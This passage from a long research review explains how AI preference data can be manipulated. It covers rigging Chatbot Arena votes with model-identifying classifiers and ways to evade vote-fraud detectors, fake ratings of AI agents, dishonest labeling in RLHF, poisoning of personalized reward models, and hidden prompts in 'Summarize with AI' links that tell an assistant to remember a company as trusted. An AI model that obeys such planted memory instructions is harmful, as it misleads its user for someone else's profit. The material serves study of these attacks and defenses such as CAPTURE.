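The researchers therefore trained classifiers to recognize each model's writing. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For each prompt and target model, they trained a logistic regression to tell the target's answers from the others by their words. With ordinary English prompts, the classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time. With the best kinds of prompts, such as math problems or questions in other languages, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Guessing from an answer's length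 alone was also more accurate than chance.

A company promoting its own model can recognize that model's answers more easily. It can search its server logs for an answer or put a hidden statistical watermark in the model's text.

### How many votes a higher rank takes

Huang and colleagues simulated the second step on about 1.7 million past votes. Their attacker recognized the target with 95% accuracy and voted only when the target seemed to be present. The table shows some of the results. A battle is one comparison of two models, whether or not the attacker votes.

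| Model and change of rank | False votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a top-five model by one place took fewer than 1,000 rigged votes in six of eight cases, and 1,236 and 3,125 in the other two. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes.

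The attacker needs far more battles than votes because the site chooses which models appear. If the site picks uniformly from 129 models, each one appears in about one in 65 battles.

This rarity also makes a 95% accurate classifier less useful than it sounds. In 10,000 battles, the target would appear about 155 times. The classifier would detect it in about 147 of those battles, but would also falsely detect it in about 490 others. The vote counts in the table nearly match the number of battles that involve the target, so they appear to exclude votes based on false detections. Those votes would probably have little effect on the target's rank, but they would make the attacker's accounts more conspicuous.

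### Moving a model without voting on it

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also uses the battles in which Huang's attacker doesn't vote. Min, Pang and colleagues counted more than 190 models on Arena, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of battles. Their attack can use the other 99% because Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between models A and B can also change model C's score.

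Suppose model A has won 60 of 100 battles against model B, and model C has won 58 of 100 against B. A and C have never been compared directly. An attacker who wants to promote C adds ten false votes for B over A. In the table, the three scores always average zero, since only the gaps between them matter.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| After ten false votes for B over A | 0.01 | −0.17 | 0.15 |

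C takes first place without any new votes on its answers. Its record against B keeps its score 0.32 above B's, so when B's score rises, C's does too. On the real site, each model has been compared with many others, so a single vote changes scores less, but it still affects models that weren't in the battle.

The attacker trains one classifier to recognize every model. In each battle, the attacker then chooses the vote that most improves the target's score relative to the model just above it. One version refits the scores from all past votes. Another needs only the published scores and estimates each vote's effect with the Elo formula used for chess ratings.

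With 20,000 rigged battles and perfect recognition, both versions raised the target by about ten places on average, while voting only on the target raised it by about four. The table shows the places gained under harder conditions.

| Condition | Voting only on the target | Every battle, using past votes | Every battle, using published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 honest votes arrive during the attack | 4 | 10 | 8 |
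| The attacker can't identify the models in half the battles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The last row confirms that the attack works through other models' battles. The first row is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because the simulation started with about 1.5 million votes and adding another 100,000 made little difference to the total.

Min and colleagues say their attack can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In their main results, the target models started around 92nd place and rose an average of one place per 2,000 votes. They count every battle as a vote, though. Counted the same way, the attack Huang and colleagues simulated usually took tens of thousands of votes to move a leading model up one place.

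A few hundred rigged votes can change a ranking when neighboring models have nearly equal scores. In a study by researchers at MIT and IBM, reported by the news site The Decoder, removing two votes out of 57,477 changed which model ranked first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so two false votes chosen at random might not have the same effect. Still, the result shows that first place can depend on a tiny difference in score.

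Min and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic test, with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and classifiers that made mistakes. The attack that used past votes raised the target model two to nine places, depending on the target. Voting only on the target raised it one to three places, even with perfect recognition. The researchers also collected answers from three models through Arena itself, using prompts the classifiers hadn't seen, and the classifiers correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30.

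### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues calculate the price of an attack as

total cost = ⌈N / m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions, m is the number each account may take, and the three c terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifiers. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defenses, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing. The attacker then pays little more than the cost of the classifiers, which was $440 in the experiments.

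Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious voters when the collaboration began. It later began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from bots. Logins raise the price of an account and CAPTCHAs raise the price of an action, while rate limits lower m.

For example, suppose an attacker needs 45,000 battles and each account allows 50. At invented prices of $1 per account and $0.002 per CAPTCHA, the attacker would spend $900 on 900 accounts, $90 on CAPTCHAs and $440 on other costs, for a total of $1,430. Halving the number of battles allowed per account would add $900. If accounts were free, the same change would add nothing, so rate limits make the attack more expensive only when logins are hard to obtain in bulk.

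Another proposal is to ignore or discount votes on prompts that someone has already used. The attacker would then have to train classifiers for each new prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. However, if the site counts a prompt as used only after a vote, the attacker could repeat it until the target model appears and pay for only 696 prompts, or about $1,530. The classifiers from Min and colleagues weaken this defense further, because they identified the right model among 25 almost 80% of the time on new prompts without retraining.

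### Finding dishonest voters

A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely an honest user would be to make an account's choices, and flag the account if its choices are less likely than those of about 99% of simulated honest users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but not one who follows the published ranking in those battles.

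The site could catch the second kind by adding random errors to the published scores, since an attacker who copied the scores would repeat the errors. Larger errors make detection easier, but they also make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

The test assumes that honest people mostly agree about which models are better. Even if they do, it would flag about one honest user in 100. It would flag people with unusual tastes more often, as some detectors of fake profiles do, but this bias matters less in a public ranking than in a personalized model.

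Min and colleagues tested this defense and two others against their own attacks. The likelihood test detected the version of the attack that uses past votes. But when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that uses only published scores was hard to detect even without this precaution.

A simpler rule suspends users who make the same choice many times in a row. Even when it allowed 100 repetitions, it removed 80% of the gain from voting on the target and abstaining otherwise. An attacker could avoid suspension by voting at random instead of abstaining.

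The third defense filters votes rather than accounts, so spreading the votes over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. It discards a vote if the current scores give the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacks that use every battle still gained six or seven places. The rule also discards honest upsets. If one model wins 75 of 100 honest battles against another, the filter leaves a record of 75 to 0, which makes the stronger model look unbeatable.

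### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", payment for votes, automated access, and more than one account per person. It says some features may require an account but doesn't specify whether voting does. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, so it's unclear how many would be excessive. Votes count toward the ranking only if the user casts them before seeing the models' names.

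New models may be the easiest targets. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model can enter the ranking once its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Suppose a new model wins half of 900 honestly judged battles against equally strong opponents, and an attacker adds 100 false wins. Its record becomes 550 wins out of 1,000, which would make it appear about 35 points stronger than it is on the usual Elo scale.

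The attacker may not have to wait long for such a model to appear. An April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says Arena may show new and leading models more often. The newer version mentions only adjustments for the ranking's integrity and users' experience. Arena corrects the scores for unequal selection, but the correction doesn't identify false votes.

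Publishing votes lets outsiders check the scores, but attackers can also use the data to choose their votes. Arena, then called LMArena, promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish every vote behind the ranking from July 2025. In its current policy, it promises to publish a fraction of the data it collects, but doesn't say whether that includes every vote.

In the January 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, Arena said it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. An anonymous internet user later drew attention by claiming to have rigged votes and won bets on the outcome. The site's operators disputed the claim. As of December 2026, no confirmed case appears to be public.

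Rankings can also be distorted without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by the AI company Cohere, covers 243 models and two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025. It reports that Arena gave a few companies much more access to testing and data than it gave others. A company that tests many private versions can release the one with the highest score, which may owe part of its lead to luck. Cohere's own models compete with those of the favored companies, but Arena's current policy confirms that companies may test several versions before release.

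### Whether the votes train other models

Arena also uses votes to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model predicted to answer it best. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes the router, which was built with more than five million votes, and its *Multimodal Max* reports that Arena updates it periodically. A campaign of false votes could therefore change which model answers people's questions, as well as which model tops a list.

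Other companies can learn from Arena's data too. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversations with the developer to help improve the model. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether these records include votes, but its public datasets do, and anyone can train a reward model on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that training on Arena data could raise a model's performance on ArenaHard, a related automated test, by up to 112% in relative terms.

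Neither study of vote rigging measured how false votes would affect a model trained on them. The effects could differ from those on the ranking, because Arena's ranking uses only which model won, while a reward model learns from the text of the answers. If an attacker always voted for one model, a reward model could learn to favor answers in that model's style, regardless of their source.

### Fake feedback about AI agents

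ERC-8004, a newer system, shows what can happen when accounts are nearly free and the operator checks almost nothing. Launched in January 2026, it is a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains and publishing ratings of them, so that people and other agents can decide which ones to hire. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all the ERC-8004 feedback on three blockchains through May 13.

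They looked for fake accounts by tracing the first payment into each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if those payments led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
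| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An exchange or employer can fund many honest people's wallets, so a shared source of money doesn't prove fraud. But the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, moving from agent to agent with the same scores and labels. Their purpose isn't always clear. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

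The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open a new wallet and rate it from there. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Shop and film ratings have the same weakness when a site doesn't check whether the reviewer bought the product or saw the film.

The registry's built-in summary is also much easier to distort than Arena's scores. It averages ratings that can be almost any number. To move an average of m over n ratings to a new value τ, an attacker needs only one rating of

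(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. A vote on Arena can't do this because it only records which answer won. Limiting ratings to 0–100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score would still raise the median agent's average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean and limiting each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also suggest grouping wallets by where their money came from, requiring proof of payment, and having reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.

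Proof of payment would probably work better against attacks on competitors than against self-promotion. An attacker would have to pay a rival before giving it a bad rating, while an owner who hires their own agent through a second wallet gets the money back, apart from fees.

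## Dishonest answers in a reward model shared by people who disagree

Some people who give false feedback only want a shared model to suit them better. Suppose a company trains one model on its customers' comparisons of answers. A customer who likes long answers may vote for the longer one even when she thinks the short one is better, to offset the votes she expects from people who prefer short answers. Researchers call people like her *strategic labelers*. She has a single real account, so checks for bots and fake accounts won't catch her. Asking other people to label the same pairs won't expose her either, since they would often disagree with her honest answers too.

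### Why exaggeration pays

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when its data omit something that influenced people's choices, such as who made them. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

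Borda count doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. In an example from the paper, most customers of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers feel this way, information about the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, even if the other 20% need it badly. Those students can't show how much they need it by voting honestly.

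People can get a better result by lying about their preferences. In the made-up example below, five users compare a short answer, a long answer and an off-topic one. Three like the short answer best, two like the long one best, and all five like the off-topic one least. The two who prefer the long answer can falsely rank the short one last.

| | Short beats long | Short beats off-topic | Long beats off-topic | Borda count: short | Borda count: long | Borda count: off-topic |
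|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two users lie | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The two users put the long answer first just by claiming to prefer the off-topic answer to the short one. They don't change any votes between the short and long answers.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO ranks answers the same way. They also pointed out that the ranking depends on which answers people compare. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Someone who can choose the comparisons might therefore change a ranking without using any false labels.

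Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on data in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to get around refusals. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13%, and it was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers. But this caution could let a dishonest minority block answers, because people can lower an answer's score by creating disagreement about it.

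### Training methods that don't reward lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a training method could remove the incentive to lie. In its setup, each labeler has true weights on a known set of features and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry rule. A dishonest labeler chooses as someone with different weights would. A method is *strategyproof* if lying never improves the outcome a labeler can expect, judged by their true weights, whatever the other labelers do. A weaker definition allows a small gain from lying.

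They found that two methods designed for people who disagree are not strategyproof. One method estimates each labeler's weights and picks the answers with the highest average score. A single labeler can take control of it. For example, suppose the features are brevity and emoji, and every weight must lie between −1 and 1. Gus dislikes brevity, Hana and Ivo like it, and none of them cares about emoji. The short answer has features (0.9, 0), and the long answer, which is full of emoji, has features (0, 1).

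| | Weights (brevity, emoji) | Score of short answer | Score of long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ivo | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gus, honest | (−1, 0) | −0.9 | 0 |
| Total if Gus is honest | | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gus, dishonest | (−1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total if Gus is dishonest | | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Gus can't exaggerate his dislike of brevity because his weight on it is already at the limit. But he can vote as though he loved emoji, and nobody else has a reason to vote against them. The model then picks the long answer, which has no value to any of the three. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one dishonest labeler in a group of any size can eliminate almost all the benefit the group could have had.

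The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the outcome that is best for the worst-off labeler, which rewards labelers for seeming badly off. In an example from the appendix of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of two labelers pretends to hate a feature that the other likes. The liar's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

Some methods are strategyproof, meaning no one can ever gain by lying, but they can produce much worse results. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to this theorem, if a strategyproof voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates, one fixed voter always decides the outcome.

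Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem by making each candidate an answer with its own feature. Each voter becomes a labeler who gives a weight of 1 to their favorite, just under 1 to their second choice, and almost 0 to the rest. A strategyproof training method would then act as a strategyproof voting rule, so one labeler would have to be a dictator, whose favorite is always chosen. Suppose there are ten labelers, and the other nine share a favorite that is the dictator's second choice and give almost no weight to the dictator's favorite. The method would choose the dictator's favorite, which has a total value of about 1, over the shared favorite, which has a total value of almost 10.

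With k labelers, a strategyproof method can therefore do k times worse than the best possible outcome. Picking one labeler at random to decide for everyone doesn't help if each has a different favorite but all share the same second choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the published abstract that this is the worst case. If people mostly want the same thing, even a single labeler will choose well for them.

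### Using the median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues make further assumptions and propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs. This method estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that would do best if the medians were as unfavorable as those margins allow. In the emoji example, the median weights are 1 for brevity and 0 for emoji, so the short answer wins despite Gus's lie.

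A median alone doesn't always stop manipulation. In the earlier examples, Ana's weights for brevity and thoroughness were (2, 1) and Ben's were (1, 3). If a third user, Jo, has weights of (4, 5), the medians are 2 and 3, so a thorough answer with features (0, 1) beats a brief one with features (1, 0). But if Ana claims a weight of 5 for brevity, the brevity median rises to 4 and the brief answer she prefers wins.

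Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model can combine any amount of one feature with any amount of another. The best model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, and exaggeration can't change it in the labeler's favor. If Ana likes a feature whose median is negative, the median stays negative however much she claims to like it. But features of language often can't be combined this freely. For example, an answer can't be both extremely brief and extremely thorough.

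The guarantee also depends on how much data each person supplies. The limit on what a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Going from 30 comparisons each to 3,000 would reduce the limit to a tenth. The comparisons must also provide information about every model that a lie could produce, not only the best one. Even then, the median can ignore a minority's strong need, such as low-income students' need for information about grants.

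Strategyproofness doesn't stop someone with a harmful goal, because a person who truly wants the model to promote a brand can push it that way by answering honestly. Strategyproofness also depends on each person having only one account. If Gus opened two fake accounts and cast the same dishonest votes from all three accounts, he would outnumber Hana and Ivo and control both medians.

### Other rules and payments

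*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes other strategyproof rules for people whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. These rules settle each choice between two answers by a vote that ignores how strongly people feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating. In one version, the system picks a person at random and follows their preference. A developer can usually train a single model that gives each person the same average benefit as they would get from this lottery.

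In theory, this lottery can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible model when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. But it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit in tests on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if people always choose the answer they prefer. In practice, someone with a mild preference may choose that answer only 60% of the time, and could gain by choosing it every time.

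This result is compatible with the Borda example, in which everyone chose consistently and two users still gained by lying, because the two systems use their scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues evaluate a model on choices between pairs like those in its training data. In that setting, users who claim to prefer the off-topic answer to the short one will sometimes get the off-topic answer. In the Borda example, the system always gives its top answer, so the same lie doesn't hurt them. RLHF pushes a model toward high-scoring answers, so the Borda example may be closer to practice.

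A company could also pay people in ways that reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can encourage people to give their opinions truthfully even when there is no correct answer to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Developers can also train a system to find a rule that discourages lying, and test the rule by searching for lies that benefit the person telling them. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) warns that a weak search can miss such lies. Some auction rules designed this way seemed strategyproof in training but failed against stronger attacks.

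### How false answers spread in a personalized model

Personalization removes much of the reason for this kind of lying, because people who disagree no longer have to share one ranking. But one person's answers can still affect another person's model. In the reward-feature model, r = w_u · φ, the features φ come from many people's comparisons, and a system may also use everyone's answers to set a starting point for new users.

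No published study appears to have poisoned a reward model with separate weights for each user, so the rest of this analysis is inference. The closest test may be in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), which studies attackers who adapt their poison as a model learns. One of its experiments uses a reward model that puts linear weights on fixed text features. That model resembles the personal part of the reward-feature model, but it uses the same weights for all users.

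If φ is frozen and the system fits each account's weights separately, false answers affect only the account that gives them. Suppose nine honest users each compare 100 pairs of responses that differ by one unit of brevity. They choose the shorter response 73% of the time, which gives each of them a brevity weight of about 1. If an attacker always chooses the longer response, the attacker's own weight falls far below zero, but the other nine weights do not change.

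The false answers affect other people if the system also fits a shared weight to everyone's data. The effect depends on whether the system gives equal influence to every answer or to every account. The table shows the shared weight in each case.

| False answers from the attacker | Every answer counts equally | Every account counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 900 | −0.55 | 0.65 |

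Bose and colleagues count every account equally in LoRe, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting more answers from the same account. But a fake account with five answers has as much influence as a real user with 500, which makes fake accounts more useful to an attacker.

New users are the most exposed to a corrupted shared weight. Suppose the system treats the shared weight as if it were worth ten answers from the new user, and estimates

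w = (10 · w_shared + n · w_own) / (10 + n),

where n is the number of answers she has given and w_own is the weight that best fits them. If the attacker has pushed the shared weight down to −0.55 and her true weight is 1, the results are as follows.

| Honest answers from the new user | Estimated weight | Predicted chance that she prefers the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 37% |
| 5 | −0.03 | 49% |
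| 30 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 200 | 0.93 | 72% |

The correct prediction is 73%. After five honest answers, the system still can't tell that she likes short ones.

If the system retrains the shared features φ, false votes can affect experienced users too. Since r = w_u · φ, a vote from account u pushes the chosen answer's features in the direction of that account's weights, w_u. This changes the answer's score for another user v in proportion to w_u · w_v. For example, if an attacker's votes shift the features by 0.2 times the fake account's weights, user v's score for the answer changes by 0.2(w_u · w_v).

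| Fake account's weights | Change in the answer's features | Change in Ana's score | Change in Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| (1, 3) | (0.2, 0.6) | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| (3, −1) | (0.6, −0.2) | +1.0 | 0 |

An account with weights of (3, −1) could therefore produce the hidden bias in the earlier brand example, which affected Ana but not Ben. The attacker would first have to use the account to vote for short, careless answers until the system learned those weights. In a real network, these votes would also change the features of similar answers, and honest users' votes would work against the attacker's.

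An operator could prevent this by never training φ on users' feedback, but personalization might then stop working. Barreto and colleagues tried fitting personal weights to features from a reward model that had learned from many raters without telling them apart. The personalized model predicted simulated users' choices no better than a model without personalization. As a compromise, the operator could learn the features from vetted raters, with each answer labeled by rater, and then freeze the features. Barreto and colleagues also suggest adding hand-built features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. If the operator also fixed the weights on those features, false votes could not change how much those qualities count.

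### How much of a personalized model is personal

Personal weights can only protect users from corrupted shared data if those weights have a real effect on predictions. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured this effect by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

All users share w̄, and each user u has their own δ_u. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how well w̄ works by itself.

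They tested the method on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, using 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the gain came from the shared part. The personal part didn't help even for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with five comparisons each, fitting personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

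On PRISM, one user's fitted weights predicted another user's choices about as well as that user's own weights did.

These results could mean that people's tastes hardly differ or that the method can't detect the differences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created simulated users with strongly conflicting tastes. Each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by everyone. The method also recovered artificial preferences added to PRISM. It can therefore detect strong differences but may have missed weaker ones. The tests on real users also used features from only one reward model.

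If these results hold more widely, personalization does little to protect people from others' dishonest answers. An attacker who corrupted the shared part of the model would change the predictions for almost everyone, including people with long histories. Personal weights would mainly protect people whose tastes clearly differ from the average, and only if they have given enough answers for the system to learn those tastes.

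An error in LoRe's published code shows how a flaw in shared data can reach every user. The code formatted chosen answers as ordinary text but left brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones. Every scoring function in the shared basis learned to identify the chosen answer from this difference in punctuation. Because LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, no user's weights could cancel this out.

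When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, about the same as the reward model without personalization. They report that the error also affected Bose and colleagues' published results, so LoRe's improvement from 61% to 71% on PRISM may not be real.

The error was accidental and affected nearly all the training data, so it doesn't show how few false answers an attacker would need. But the error would have been easy to miss in an ordinary test, because the test data contained the same brackets, which made the model look more accurate. An operator who tests a model on comparisons from the same users who trained it could miss deliberate poisoning in the same way.

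## False preferences written into an assistant's memory

An assistant that stores its user's preferences as text can pick up a false one without any training. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that companies have been hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link containing a prompt that tells the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

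An attacker can also plant a sentence in an email, shared document or tool result that claims to describe what the user wants. If the assistant saves that sentence to memory, it can affect answers long afterward with no further effort from the attacker.

### Real changes of mind and planted ones

An assistant can't refuse every change to its memory, because people change their minds. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a sentence saying that she now wants short summaries without code. She may have become a manager. She may want short answers for daily meetings and long ones for design reviews, or she may be joking after a long answer. Or an attacker may have put the sentence in a file that the assistant just opened.

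Simple rules for such cases use recency (how long ago something last confirmed the old preference) and provenance (the channel through which the new statement arrived). Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such rule can work. It depends on the total variation distance δ between the statistics of genuine and planted statements. This distance is 0 if the two kinds have identical timing and sources, and 1 if they never overlap. If a rule accepts a share G of genuine statements and a share F of planted ones, G − F can't exceed δ. The false acceptances F and false rejections 1 − G therefore satisfy

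F + (1 − G) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the made-up example below, timing is the same for both kinds of statement, and δ is 0.3.

| Where the statement appears | Genuine changes | Planted statements |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own messages | 60% | 30% |
| Documents and tool results | 40% | 70% |

Some planted statements appear in the user's messages because people paste text they have found elsewhere. A rule that accepts only statements from the user's messages lets in 30% of planted statements and rejects 40% of genuine ones. These two error rates add up to 70%, the lowest possible total. Accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a total of 100%. A rule strict enough to let in only 10% of planted statements would have to reject at least 60% of genuine ones. An attacker who imitates the timing and sources of genuine changes can make δ smaller, which worsens this trade-off.

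Hossain and colleagues estimated δ at about 0.335 on 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted changes, which puts the minimum total of the two error rates at 66.5%. A filter that used only provenance let in 20.8% of the planted changes and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones, which is at the limit. The filter ignores recency, so recency apparently added nothing useful on this sample. A classifier that read the whole history got about 83.5% of held-out cases right, which corresponds to a total of 33%.

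The assistant can also ask the user. With δ at 0.3 and equal numbers of genuine and planted statements, the best rule based on recency and provenance is wrong 35% of the time. If users answer a question correctly 92% of the time, as the simulated users in *CAPTURE* did, always asking lowers the error rate to 8%. Asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience of a question is less than 27% of the harm from a wrong decision. This assumes that the attacker can't influence the answer.

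### Quarantine and clarifying questions

In CAPTURE, a small language model first turns each statement about a preference into a record of its content, scope, likely duration and source. A second component, the gate, compares the record with the history and chooses one of six actions:

- keep the old preference
- add a new one
- limit a preference to one context, such as daily meetings
- replace the old preference
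- quarantine the new one
- ask the user

The gate triggers a question when its probabilities are spread too evenly over the six actions. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold to limit questions to at most one of every 12 turns.

The system stores each accepted preference in one of three layers: stable traits, preferences tied to a context, and short-term goals. Its confidence in them fades at base rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per day respectively, so without new evidence it halves in about 69, 7 and 1.4 days. Replacing a stable preference takes two confident readings of the user's own statements in separate sessions, or three in one session, so a single sentence isn't enough.

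A quarantined statement stays in storage but can't affect any answer. Its weight falls as exp(−0.135t), where t is the number of days, and reaches 15% after two weeks. The system then removes it unless other evidence has confirmed it. Of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended this way.

### Security and adaptation in the tests

To test CAPTURE, Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,400 episodes with 12 to 20 turns each. Language models wrote the text. The episodes cover stable preferences, genuine changes, jokes and typos, poisoning, and conflicts between preferences and safety. The results come from 480 held-out episodes with 96 simulated users. In the table, poisoning counts as successful only if the assistant stores the planted preference and later follows it.

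| Method | Genuine updates followed | Poisoning success, average | Planted in outside content | Pasted by the user | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency-based memory | 85.7% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | – |
| Provenance filter | 74.1% | 20.0% | 4.8% | 43.6% | 22.1% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels as CAPTURE | 82.1% | 15.9% | – | – | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 7.0% | 17.5% | 24.7% |

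The average also includes attacks through poisoned summaries. Recency-based memory follows nearly every update, whoever wrote it. The provenance filter accepts only text in the user's messages, so it blocks most attacks from outside content but fails when the user pastes the planted text. The "Summarize with AI" buttons would probably get past the filter too, because a click submits the company's prompt as if the user had written it.

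The transformer has none of CAPTURE's memory layers but performs nearly as well on both measures. Most of the improvement over simpler methods therefore seems to come from training on labeled examples of genuine and planted changes.

An attacker can also exploit that training. The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's weights, wrote 32 versions of each planted statement, and used the copy to choose the one most likely to get through. This more than doubled the success rate, to 24.7%, and raised it to 38.1% for pasted text. The filter checks only the source, so rewording barely helped against it. The 2.6-point gap between the two methods has a 95% interval from −1.9 to 7.2, so the test doesn't show which is more secure against this attacker. CAPTURE still follows more genuine updates than the filter.

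Slow attacks also work against CAPTURE. About a fifth of the successful attacks repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks much like a person's tastes gradually changing.

The data are a further reason for caution. CAPTURE learned from episodes made by the same program as the test episodes, although the test episodes had different users, topics and attack wordings and were written by a different language model. When twelve outsiders wrote 240 new attacks, 18.3% succeeded against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter. Hossain and colleagues also collected the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, then inserted attacks into them. These attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the filter, with widely overlapping intervals, and CAPTURE's questions always received the answer that matched the person's own labels. CAPTURE's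 advantage on real histories was clearer in personalization, where a judge preferred its answers to those of a model without personalization 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the filter's answers. CAPTURE also adds about 2.5 seconds to each turn, while the filter adds half a second.

### How memory design affects the risk

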